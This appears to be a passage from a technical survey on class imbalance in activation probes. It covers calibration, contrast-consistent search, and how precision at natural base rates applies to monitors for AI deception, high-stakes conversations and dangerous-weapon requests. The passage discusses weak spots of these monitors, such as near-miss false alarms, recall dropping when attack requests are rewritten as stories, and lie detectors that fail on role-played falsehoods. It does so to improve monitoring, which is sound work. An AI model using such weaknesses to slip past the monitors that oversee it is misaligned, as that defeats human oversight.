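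It also requires the probe's outputs to be accurate probabilities for its own training mix. A strong penalty on the weights can make the outputs underconfident. Recalibrating the probe on validation data with natural label frequencies corrects this. Platt scaling, for example, fits a logistic regression with the probe's raw score as its only input.

### Rebalancing and calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if, among the examples it gives a 20% probability, about 20% are positive. Most of the evidence that rebalancing harms calibration comes from medicine, where doctors act on the predicted risk.

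*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) examined downsampling, oversampling and SMOTE for logistic regression, the kind of model most probes use. According to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), all three methods made the models strongly overestimate the rarer class's probability, and none gave a higher AUROC than leaving the data unchanged. They improved the balance between TPR and TNR, but only as much as moving the threshold did.

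Later studies in the same review report similar results. A comparison of 1,566 models built on four health databases found that random oversampling and downsampling generally didn't raise AUROC and led to overestimated risks. Another study, covering ten clinical datasets and more than 600,000 patients, found no systematic improvement in ranking and consistently worse calibration. The review also covers 71 empirical studies that use SMOTE. None of them reports a measure of calibration, so readers couldn't tell whether SMOTE had made calibration worse.

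*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measures how resampling's harm to calibration grows with imbalance in models that combine many decision trees. It uses expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, downsampling raised this error from 0.008 to 0.395. SMOTE raised it by only about 0.009 on average across five datasets.

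The paper attributes the jump largely to training sets that are too small after downsampling. But it also finds that correcting for the changed base rate reverses the jump, which suggests that the base rate itself accounts for much of it. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would output 0.5 for every example, giving an error of 0.486 on this dataset. The same correction doesn't work after SMOTE, because the synthetic examples change the distribution within the rare class. Recalibration reduced the error by up to 66% with almost no loss in AUROC. A 66% reduction would lower an error of 0.395 to about 0.13, so recalibration may not fully correct the most extreme cases.

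These models mostly use tables of patient data, while a probe may have thousands of activations as inputs, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to probes, but the shift in the base rate will. The shift does no harm if the probe is only used to test whether a layer contains a concept, since it doesn't affect AUROC and a threshold set on validation data compensates for it. A monitor that has to report a probability needs the correction.

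### When only a handful of positives exist

The case for keeping all the negatives should be strongest when positives are very scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a 2025 workshop paper on whether a probe can detect rare misbehaviour in a language model after training on only a few confirmed cases. As stand-ins, they used spam detection in the Enron emails (1,750 negatives) and MASK, a benchmark in which a model gives dishonest answers under pressure (340 negatives). They trained each kind of probe both with all the negatives and with only as many negatives as positives.

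The table gives the average gain from keeping all the negatives, for the five kinds of probe with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 1%. The SMS messages test how well the spam probes transfer to a different kind of text.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
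| MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives raised AUROC on the original tasks by about 0.05 with up to ten positives, but by almost nothing with 50 or more. The variance formula may explain the difference. Extra negatives nearly halve the noise variance in both cases, but there is much less noise to remove with 100 positives.

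Recall on SMS spam was worse when the probes were trained on all the negatives. The extra negatives all came from Enron emails, so the probes may have become better at recognising ordinary Enron email rather than spam in general. Someone building a monitor would do better to collect negatives from many sources than to add thousands from one.

For "imbalanced training" in this study, the linear probes used balanced class weights, so ten positives together counted as much as 1,750 negatives. The comparison is therefore between weighting and downsampling, and it doesn't show how an unweighted probe would perform.

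In scikit-learn, the library that Tyagi and Heimersheim used for their linear probes, balanced weights add up to the number of examples. With ten positives, the weights total 1,760 if every negative is kept and 20 if only ten are. The main results use the same penalty setting throughout, so the penalty was 88 times weaker relative to the data in the first case. With 100 positives, it was only about nine times weaker, so differences in the penalty could also produce a gain that fades as positives increase. An appendix repeats the comparison with the penalty chosen by cross-validation, which is the fairer test.

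The test set was balanced so that imbalance in the training data wouldn't skew the two metrics, but neither metric requires a balanced test set. Adding the spare negatives to the test set would have given the same expected scores and a more reliable threshold for the 1% limit.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to write new spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way worked best for the top five probes, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, roughly as much as doubling the real positives. Increasing the positives ten- or twentyfold made the results worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were nearly alike, so a probe could learn the generator's style.

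Kantamneni and colleagues tested changing the probe's inputs instead of the data. They suspected that features from sparse autoencoders might help when one class is rare, because a probe built on a few meaningful features has less to learn. They varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, used the same share in the training and test sets, and scored by AUROC. At each step, they used validation data to pick the best method, once from five standard methods and once from those five plus the autoencoder probes. On average over the 113 datasets, adding the autoencoder probes brought no meaningful improvement at any share of positives.

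The selection procedure chose autoencoder probes more often when the labels were most imbalanced. This may be noise, because a validation set of 205 examples with 5% positives has only about ten positives. Test scores for single datasets can be just as noisy. The smallest test sets have around 100 examples, so at 5% positives an AUROC of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.09. The average over all datasets is much more reliable, but it compares methods at the same label mix, so it doesn't show whether balancing the training data would have helped any method.

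## Imbalance when the probe is trained without labels

Downsampling, class weights and matched negatives all require knowing which examples are positive, so they cannot be used with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to find what a language model represents as true when human labels may be wrong or missing. CCS still depends on the label mix, because one of its steps works properly only if "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often.

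### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Write out each yes/no question twice, once with each answer: "Is a cat a mammal? Yes" and "Is a cat a mammal? No". Exactly one of the two is true.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and the mean of all the "No" activations from each "No" activation.
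4. Search for a probe that gives the two versions opposite and confident probabilities of being true.
5. Answer "Yes" if the "Yes" version gets the higher probability.

The third step is there because the two versions also differ in their last word, and without it the probe could simply learn to tell "Yes" from "No". For the fourth step, let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probe's outputs for the two versions. CCS minimises the average over all pairs of

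$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the right-hand term, the confidence loss, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

This loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the one with the higher test accuracy, which requires labels. They also describe a way to choose without labels. Joining two statements from opposite groups with "and" must give a false statement, so whichever group the combined statement falls in is the false one.

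Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%. The researchers had balanced the labels in every dataset. Their direct-question baseline relied on balance too, since they moved its threshold until half of its answers were "Yes". If 95% of the correct answers were "Yes", a classifier forced to say "No" half the time could not exceed 55% accuracy.

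Imbalance here means unequal numbers of questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and questions whose correct answer is "No". True and false statements are always equal in number, because each pair contains one of each.

### What subtracting the means removes

Suppose that, along some direction, truth adds +1 to the activation of a true statement and −1 to that of a false one. Let $p$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes". The "Yes" versions then have a mean of $p - (1-p) = 2p-1$, and the "No" versions have a mean of $1-2p$. Subtracting these means changes the gap between the two versions of a question:

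$$\text{correct answer "Yes":}\quad [1-(2p-1)] - [-1-(1-2p)] = 4(1-p)$$

$$\text{correct answer "No":}\quad [-1-(2p-1)] - [1-(1-2p)] = -4p$$

With balanced answers, the subtraction leaves the gaps unchanged at +2 and −2. At $p = 0.95$, it changes them to +0.2 and −3.8, so a little noise can flip the answer to a typical "Yes" question. The table adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each gap. The last column shows the variance of the gap without noise, which matters for the search itself.

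| Correct answers that are "Yes" | Gap, "Yes" questions | Gap, "No" questions | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | −2.0 | 100.0% | 50% | 4.00 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 | 95.6% | 80% | 2.56 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 80.9% | 90% | 1.44 |
| 95% | 0.2 | −3.8 | 67.3% | 95% | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | none | 50.0% | 100% | 0 |

Label imbalance pushes this probe towards the rarer answer, whereas it pushes a probe trained with labels towards the common one. When 95% of the answers are "Yes", the probe gets about a third of the "Yes" questions wrong and almost none of the "No" questions.

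The subtraction shifts every gap by the same amount, so the order of the questions and the AUROC along this direction stay the same. In principle, a different threshold would restore the accuracy. The probe's constant $b$ can't provide it, because $b$ raises both versions of a question equally and step 5 only compares them. A researcher can't work out the right threshold from the data either, because the difference between the two means combines the effect of the last word with the effect of truth, and separating them requires the labels.

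### Why the search can miss the truth direction

This calculation assumes that CCS has found the right direction, but imbalance also makes that less likely. The variance of the truth gap is $16p(1-p)$, which falls from 4 with balanced answers to 0.76 at $p = 0.95$. Another feature whose gap between the two versions has a variance of 1 would be a quarter as prominent as truth on balanced data but more prominent than truth at $p = 0.95$.

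Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method that would fail in the same way. It uses the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, which is the direction in which they vary most, and it averaged 70.1% on their balanced data. CCS has no explicit preference for high variance, but Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the confidence loss creates one. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each part of the loss alone, using five datasets where CCS worked well. The confidence loss alone gave average accuracies of 81–100%, close to the full method. The consistency loss alone gave 60–70%, because a direction with little variance satisfies it easily.

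In COPA, a dataset of questions about the likelier cause or effect of an event, another feature is more prominent than truth. CCS averaged 59% there with activations from the answer itself. Schouten and Bloem used a method that ranks directions by how strongly the paired activations contrast. They looked at the examples with the most extreme values along the top direction and found that it separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. With this ranking, a researcher can see without labels whether one direction stands out, but still has to inspect examples to find out whether that direction is truth.

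### Tests on sentiment and inference questions

Angsten and Hays discovered the problem while trying to replicate the original CCS results, and described it in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023). They removed some of the questions that had one of the two answers to create a chosen imbalance, then trained CCS as before. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, performance dropped considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the drop was smaller and became considerable only at about 10/90. They were surprised by how well CCS tolerated imbalance on some datasets.

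Both accuracy and AUROC fell on IMDB. A shifted threshold can lower accuracy but not AUROC, so CCS probably also found worse directions. Removing questions also shrinks the training set, but this probably doesn't explain much of the drop, since Burns and colleagues found that CCS often works with only a few pairs.

Angsten and Hays also show that an answer can flip without random noise. In the example they draw, one of three questions has the answer "Yes", and truth separates some pairs more widely than others. Subtracting the means flips a weakly separated pair, so accuracy is 66.7% even along the correct direction. If the separation were equal, as in the table, no pair would flip without noise. The amount of imbalance CCS can tolerate therefore depends on how uniformly a model represents truth, which could be one reason the datasets differ.

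### Tests on mathematics and computer commands

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested more extreme mixes. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, both written by language models. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and measured how well each method ranked correct test solutions above incorrect ones. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which judged each solution without writing out any reasoning.

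Training only on correct solutions made CCS and the principal-component method significantly worse, as the derivation predicts. When trained only on incorrect solutions, both methods did about as well as on balanced data, or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. The derivation predicts that this would be just as harmful, since the variance of the truth gap is also zero at $p = 0$.

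The model may represent some incorrect solutions as false more strongly than others. Subtracting the means removes only the average effect of truth, so if that effect varies between solutions, the direction can still stand out. Suppose that truth contributes ±$s$ instead of ±1, with $s$ spread evenly between 0 and 2 across the incorrect solutions. The gap then has a variance of 1.33, about the same as in the idealised model with 91% of answers "Yes". The model may represent correct solutions as true more uniformly, which would leave less variance. An 8-billion-parameter model that can't do the arithmetic may also represent some incorrect solutions as correct, in which case the training set was less imbalanced in the model's representations than in its labels. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

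The same study used labels to choose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths data and which end of each unsupervised probe's direction meant "true". Someone without labels would probably get worse results. These choices can't easily explain the asymmetry, though, because they applied to both extremes.

The other test is closer to a situation where someone might want to train a probe without labels. Each example is a sequence of ten computer commands written by an AI system, and the malicious sequences download and run dummy malware. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except a probe trained on a separate, easy dataset of labelled number comparisons. That probe reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data. The number-comparison probe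 wasn't trained on the command sequences, so their label mix couldn't affect it, but its success depended on whether a direction learned from comparing numbers also worked for judging commands.

Mean subtraction can't be the only cause of the low scores, because some of the methods that stayed at or below 0.75 prompt the model for an answer and don't use mean-subtracted activations. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance was already low on balanced data, which it attributes to prominent features such as answer length, and that imbalance often lowered it further. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths on average, so a probe that detected length would be useless for this task.

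Even the score of 0.75 may overstate how well the methods detect malice. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A perfect detector of that model's style would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one in 58% of pairs and tie in the other 42%, which gives an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79.

CCS is also no longer the strongest method that works without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It scored 77.0% on GSM8K, compared with 67.0% for CCS. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 90.9%, compared with 63.0% for CCS. On the command sequences, Canavan and colleagues replaced it with a prompting method that needs less compute and tends to produce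 labels of similar accuracy. This prompting method was among those that did not exceed 0.75 with mostly safe training data.

### Rebalancing with guessed labels

Canavan and colleagues suggest using a weak classifier, such as the model's direct answers, to guess the labels and then resampling the training set to balance the guesses, but they did not test this. The classifier would have to find the rare answers well enough to balance the data, and if it could do that reliably, there would be less need for CCS.

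Suppose the correct answer is "Yes" for 95% of the questions, and the weak classifier is right on 80% of the "Yes" questions and 80% of the "No" questions. It labels 23% of all questions "No", but the correct answer to 83% of those is "Yes". Drawing equal numbers of questions from its "Yes" and "No" groups therefore lowers the true share of "Yes" answers only from 95% to 91%.

| Weak classifier's accuracy on each class | "Yes" share after resampling, from 95% | "Yes" share after resampling, from 99% |
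|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 98% |
| 95% | 75% | 92% |

Resampling can't help if the training data contain no "No" questions. It can also make another feature more prominent. For example, a weak classifier that reacts to long answers would sort long and short answers into different groups, and CCS might then find length instead of truth. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that such prominent features could undermine the rebalancing.

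Rewording the questions can balance the answers, but it still leaves the probe a shortcut. If a researcher asks "Is this solution correct?" for a random half of the solutions and "Is this solution incorrect?" for the rest, about half of the right answers are "Yes" whatever the mix of solutions. But when 95% of the solutions are correct, a probe that detects whether a statement calls the solution correct will agree with the truth 95% of the time. It also gives opposite answers to the two versions of every question, so it satisfies the consistency loss. A model may well represent such a feature separately from truth. For statements about cities, Schouten and Bloem found one direction for truth and another for whether the statement contained a negation. Subtracting the means separately for each wording would remove this shortcut but bring back the original imbalance.

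A small labelled sample solves part of the problem. If 95% of the correct answers are "Yes", labelling 100 random questions estimates that share with a standard error of about two percentage points. The researcher can then set the threshold so that the probe answers "Yes" at the estimated rate, and use the same labels to decide which end of the direction means "true". This doesn't fix a direction that tracks sentiment or length instead of truth. With enough examples of the rare answer, it may be better to train an ordinary probe. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested such probes with as few as one to ten positive examples. At a base rate of 1%, finding ten would require labelling about 1,000 random questions.

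## From a test score to performance at natural frequencies

A probe can do well on a balanced test set and still be wrong about most of the examples it flags in a natural dataset. Suppose a researcher wants to search a chess database for positional exchange sacrifices, where a player gives up a rook for a bishop or knight to get a lasting advantage, which is hard to define in a program. The researcher trains a probe on annotated positions and tests it on 1,000 positions with the motif and 1,000 without. The probe flags 900 of the positives and 10 of the negatives, so 900 of the 910 flagged positions are correct.

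The researcher then runs the probe on a million positions from the database. Suppose one in a thousand contains a sacrifice. If the error rates stay the same, the probe finds 900 of the 1,000 sacrifices but also flags 1% of the other 999,000 positions, which is 9,990. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged positions contain a sacrifice.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. Among all examples, a share π·TPR are positive and flagged, and a share (1−π)·FPR are negative and flagged, so

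$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot TPR}{\pi\cdot TPR + (1-\pi)\cdot FPR}$$

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, precision is 98.9% at a base rate of 50%, 47.6% at 1% and 8.3% at 0.1%. The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{TPR}{FPR}$$

A "yes" from this probe multiplies the odds by 90, whatever the base rate. In the chess database, it raises them from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 11. That may be good enough for a search, since the researcher has to check an average of about 12 flagged positions to find each sacrifice, compared with 1,000 random ones.

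People rarely know the natural base rate exactly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. If the motif occurs in one in 2,000 to one in 500 positions, the probe's precision ranges from 4% to 15%.

### The false positive rate a target precision requires

Solving the formula for the FPR gives the highest rate that still achieves a target precision $r$:

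$$FPR = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot TPR\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}$$

The table applies this to a probe with a TPR of 90%. The last column gives the number of independent negatives the probe must label without error to confirm the false positive rate needed for 90% precision, as explained below.

| Base rate | Highest FPR for 50% precision | Highest FPR for 90% precision | Error-free negatives needed for 90% |
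|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 270 |
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.090% | 0.010% | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0090% | 0.0010% | 300,000 |

For rare concepts, lowering the FPR improves precision far more than raising the TPR does. At a base rate of 0.1%, a perfect TPR would raise the chess probe's precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting its FPR to 0.1% would raise precision to 47.4%.

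Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to computer security in *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection* (2000), where he argued that an effective intrusion detector needs a low false positive rate as well as a high true positive rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, adds that the data-mining methods popular at the time failed because they couldn't get below about one false alarm per thousand harmless events. At that rate, a system that checks a million harmless events a day would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. Erbacher thinks people still misjudge how low the rate has to be.

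Even a very low false positive rate (FPR) can produce more false alarms than there are attacks. *Effective Pivot Attack Detection via System and Network Information* (2026) describes Stitch, a system that detects attackers who use one compromised machine to reach others. On a shared university server, its overall FPR was 0.005%. But between days 24 and 49 of the trial, legitimate database traffic set off about nine false alerts a day, more than 200 in total, while the researchers staged 85 attacks on the server. They consider this number manageable for administrators. When people can check every alert, the number of false alarms per day may matter more than precision.

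### How many negatives it takes to verify a low rate

If a probe's true false positive rate is $u$, the chance that it makes no errors on $n$ independent negatives is $(1-u)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $u$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a probe makes no errors on 3,000 negatives, the researcher can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 0.1%. This is enough to support 90% precision at a base rate of 1%, but only about 47% at a base rate of 0.1%.

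A test that allows no errors will reject many good probes. A probe with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would make no errors on 3,000 negatives only 22% of the time. With 20,000 negatives, the researcher could accept up to 12 errors and still show that the rate is below the limit. The same probe would then pass about 79% of the time.

The 1,000 negatives in the exchange-sacrifice test are too few to estimate the FPR precisely. With 10 false positives, the 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which puts precision in the database between 5% and 16% even if the TPR and base rate are known exactly. The calculation also assumes that the negatives are independent and that the researcher did not use them to choose the threshold.

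### When natural examples differ from the test set

Converting a test score this way assumes that only the class proportions change. Within each class, natural examples must look like the test examples, so that TPR and FPR stay the same. Statisticians call this assumption label shift.

Near-misses, negatives that closely resemble positives, often break this assumption. For exchange sacrifices, a near-miss might be a position in which a player has simply blundered a rook for a bishop. Suppose the annotators left such positions out of the test set, but they make up 2% of natural negatives and the probe flags 40% of them. The natural FPR is then

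$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 40\% = 1.78\%$$

Precision falls from 8.3% to 4.8%. The near-misses cause nearly as many false alarms as all the other negatives together.

Matched negatives cause the opposite error. A researcher who fills the test set with near-misses to find out what a probe detects will overestimate its natural FPR. To correct for this, the researcher can measure the FPR separately on ordinary negatives and near-misses, then average the two rates, weighted by how common each type is among natural negatives.

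Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured both rates for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary benign prompts but 6.71% of benign security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known data breach happened. The reported percentages suggest that the second set had only 149 prompts, of which the probe flagged 10, so the true rate for such questions could be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

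The paper gives no natural base rate, but we can calculate precision for an assumed one. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the probe catches 91.4% of attacks, as it did in the test set of short attack prompts. Precision would be 11.6% if all benign prompts were ordinary and 1.3% if all were near-misses. If one benign prompt in ten were a near-miss, precision would be 6.6%, and near-misses would cause slightly more than half the false alarms.

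The same pattern occurs in other detectors. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 2.7% on ordinary conversations and 6.6% on harmless ones that resemble scams. The 6.6% comes from five false alarms in 76 conversations (95% interval 2.8% to 14.5%), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Positives can change too, which affects the TPR. When another Gemini model rewrote the cyberattack requests as stories, the selected probe caught only 57.5% of them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception on language models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' false statements.

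To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets that separate truth from features that usually accompany it. In one of them, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the incorrect answer follows it. A probe that has learned to detect whether the model follows instructions will label the correct answer false and the incorrect answer true. Each of the eight probes failed on at least one dataset. When a probe fails like this, its TPR and FPR from the original test are a poor guide to its precision on other data, even if the base rate there is known exactly.

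### Checking the conversion on a natural sample

A researcher can test the assumption by running the probe on a random natural sample, with the threshold already fixed:

1. Measure the share of examples that the probe flags. This needs no labels.
2. Compare it with the predicted share, $\pi\cdot TPR + (1-\pi)\cdot FPR$.
3. Label a random sample of the flagged examples. The share that are positive is a direct estimate of precision.
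4. Label some unflagged examples to look for missed positives.

In the chess example, the researcher would expect the probe to flag 1.09% of positions, but with the near-misses it would flag 1.87%. The difference shows that something is wrong, though a higher base rate could also contribute to it. By labelling 200 flagged positions, the researcher could estimate precision with a standard error of about two percentage points.

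Measuring recall is much harder. The probe misses 100 sacrifices among roughly 989,000 unflagged positions, so a random sample of 1,000 of these positions would probably contain none. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more of the missed positives, but the researcher must then weight each example by the inverse of its sampling probability to avoid biasing the recall estimate. The sample may still miss positives with very low scores.

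The labels for flagged examples also depend on what counts as a positive. In *ADR* (2026), human analysts reviewed alerts from a security system for AI agents. They classified 34% as true positives, 17% as correct but harmless, mostly from the company's own security testers, and 49% as false positives. Precision is therefore 34% or 51%, depending on whether the harmless alerts count as positives. The researchers also built a benchmark for the system, which they say isn't meant to match how often each kind of incident occurs in practice.

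### How researchers test probes for rare behaviour

Probes that monitor language models usually have to detect something rare, but their test sets often contain equal numbers of positives and negatives. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's actions or answers could have serious consequences. They tested the probes on six existing datasets, which they balanced after removing ambiguous cases. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, but at an FPR of 1% the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

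At those rates, precision would be 98% on the balanced data, 30% at a base rate of 1% and 4% at 0.1%. High-stakes conversations could be fairly common in some services, such as a medical chatbot, and precision would be 83% at a base rate of 10%. These figures may be too optimistic because the ambiguous cases that McKenzie and colleagues removed would occur in real traffic. In a separate test with hand-written prompts, their probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency". One of their test sets has only 86 examples, 43 of them negative. An observed FPR of at most 1% on that set means no false alarms, so the set can't show whether the true rate is close to 1%.

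Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, evaluated a system on production traffic for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system is designed to detect attempts to get dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, which is a separate language model. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

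| | Positives in the test data | Main metric | False positive rate | Natural traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | 50% | AUROC, recall at a fixed FPR | 1% | No |
| *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* | 50% | AUROC, recall at a fixed FPR | 1% | No |
| Kramár and colleagues | Attacks and benign prompts scored separately | Weighted error rate | 0.7% ordinary, 6.71% near-misses | Partly |
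| Cunningham and colleagues | Natural share, unknown | Share of traffic flagged | At most about 0.05% for refusals | Yes |

The flag rate in the last row includes correct refusals as well as false alarms. It therefore gives an upper limit on the FPR when attacks are rare, but it isn't enough to calculate precision. Suppose one query in 100,000 were an attack and the system caught 90% of attacks. Only 1.8% of refusals would then be correct, even though the system would wrongly refuse only about one harmless query in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues measured the system's resistance to attack separately, by paying people to try to defeat it.

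*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported a smaller test of this kind on an earlier version of the system. In 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. A test of that size can detect a serious false-alarm problem. But if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the sample would contain only about five attacks, far too few to estimate recall.

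The Gemini probes paper used the rarity of attacks to choose a threshold. Its main formula weights the FPR on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. At a base rate of 0.1%, this treats one missed attack as equal to about 100 false alarms. At 0.01%, the same weights would make a missed attack equal to about 1,000 false alarms, so anyone who reuses them should check whether the trade-off still makes sense.

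### What a 1% false positive rate counts

A false positive rate (FPR) can be measured per token (the short pieces of text a language model processes), per turn or per conversation. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) describes a threshold that gives a 1% FPR across the responses in a calibration set, separate from any deployed system's traffic. The share of deceptive responses in the test data affects neither that threshold nor the probe's recall.

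*Did you lie?* (2026) found that the released code instead pools the token scores from all the calibration responses and sets the threshold at their 99th percentile. The replication matched the published results only when it used this method. A response's score is the average of its token scores, and averages vary less than single values, so this threshold probably flags fewer than 1% of the calibration responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that small changes, such as using a different layer, can greatly change recall.

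*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false claims by AI agents, using records of everything an agent did during a task. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive records when the FPR on neutral turns was 2%, but only 18.9% when the FPR was 1%. The precision formula does not apply directly to these figures because the FPR is calculated over turns and recall is calculated over whole records.

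A monitor's false positive rate (FPR) can be much higher per task than per turn. If a monitor flags a task whenever any of its 20 turns crosses the threshold, and errors on different turns are independent, an FPR of 2% per turn becomes $1-0.98^{20}$, or 33% per task. Errors within a task are probably correlated, which would lower this figure. To calculate precision, researchers should measure the base rate, TPR and FPR on the unit that someone will review or block, whether that is a turn or a task.

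### When to use the natural base rate

When someone will use the probe as a detector, the right precision to report is the one at the natural base rate, which determines how many alarms will be false and how much work reviewers will have. A chess researcher who wants to search a database needs the 8.3% precision, because the 98.9% from the balanced test applies to a database in which half of all positions contain an exchange sacrifice.

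How often a concept occurs is irrelevant to whether a layer carries it. Positions that the chess probe labels "yes" are about 83 times as likely to contain the motif as positions drawn at random from the database, which is strong evidence that the activations contain information about the motif or something closely associated with it. AUROC or balanced accuracy is the better measure for testing whether a layer carries a concept.

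When a detector has several stages, each stage has its own base rate. If a second classifier checks only the positions that the chess probe has flagged, its base rate is 8.3% instead of 0.1%. If it had the same TPR (90%) and FPR (1%) as the probe, and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would raise precision to 89% and lower recall to 81%. But the errors may not be independent, because both classifiers may wrongly flag the same near-misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that on attempted attacks, their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than the scores of two such classifiers correlated with each other. This makes it useful to combine a probe with a separate classifier, but the second stage's FPR still has to be measured on examples that the first stage has flagged.
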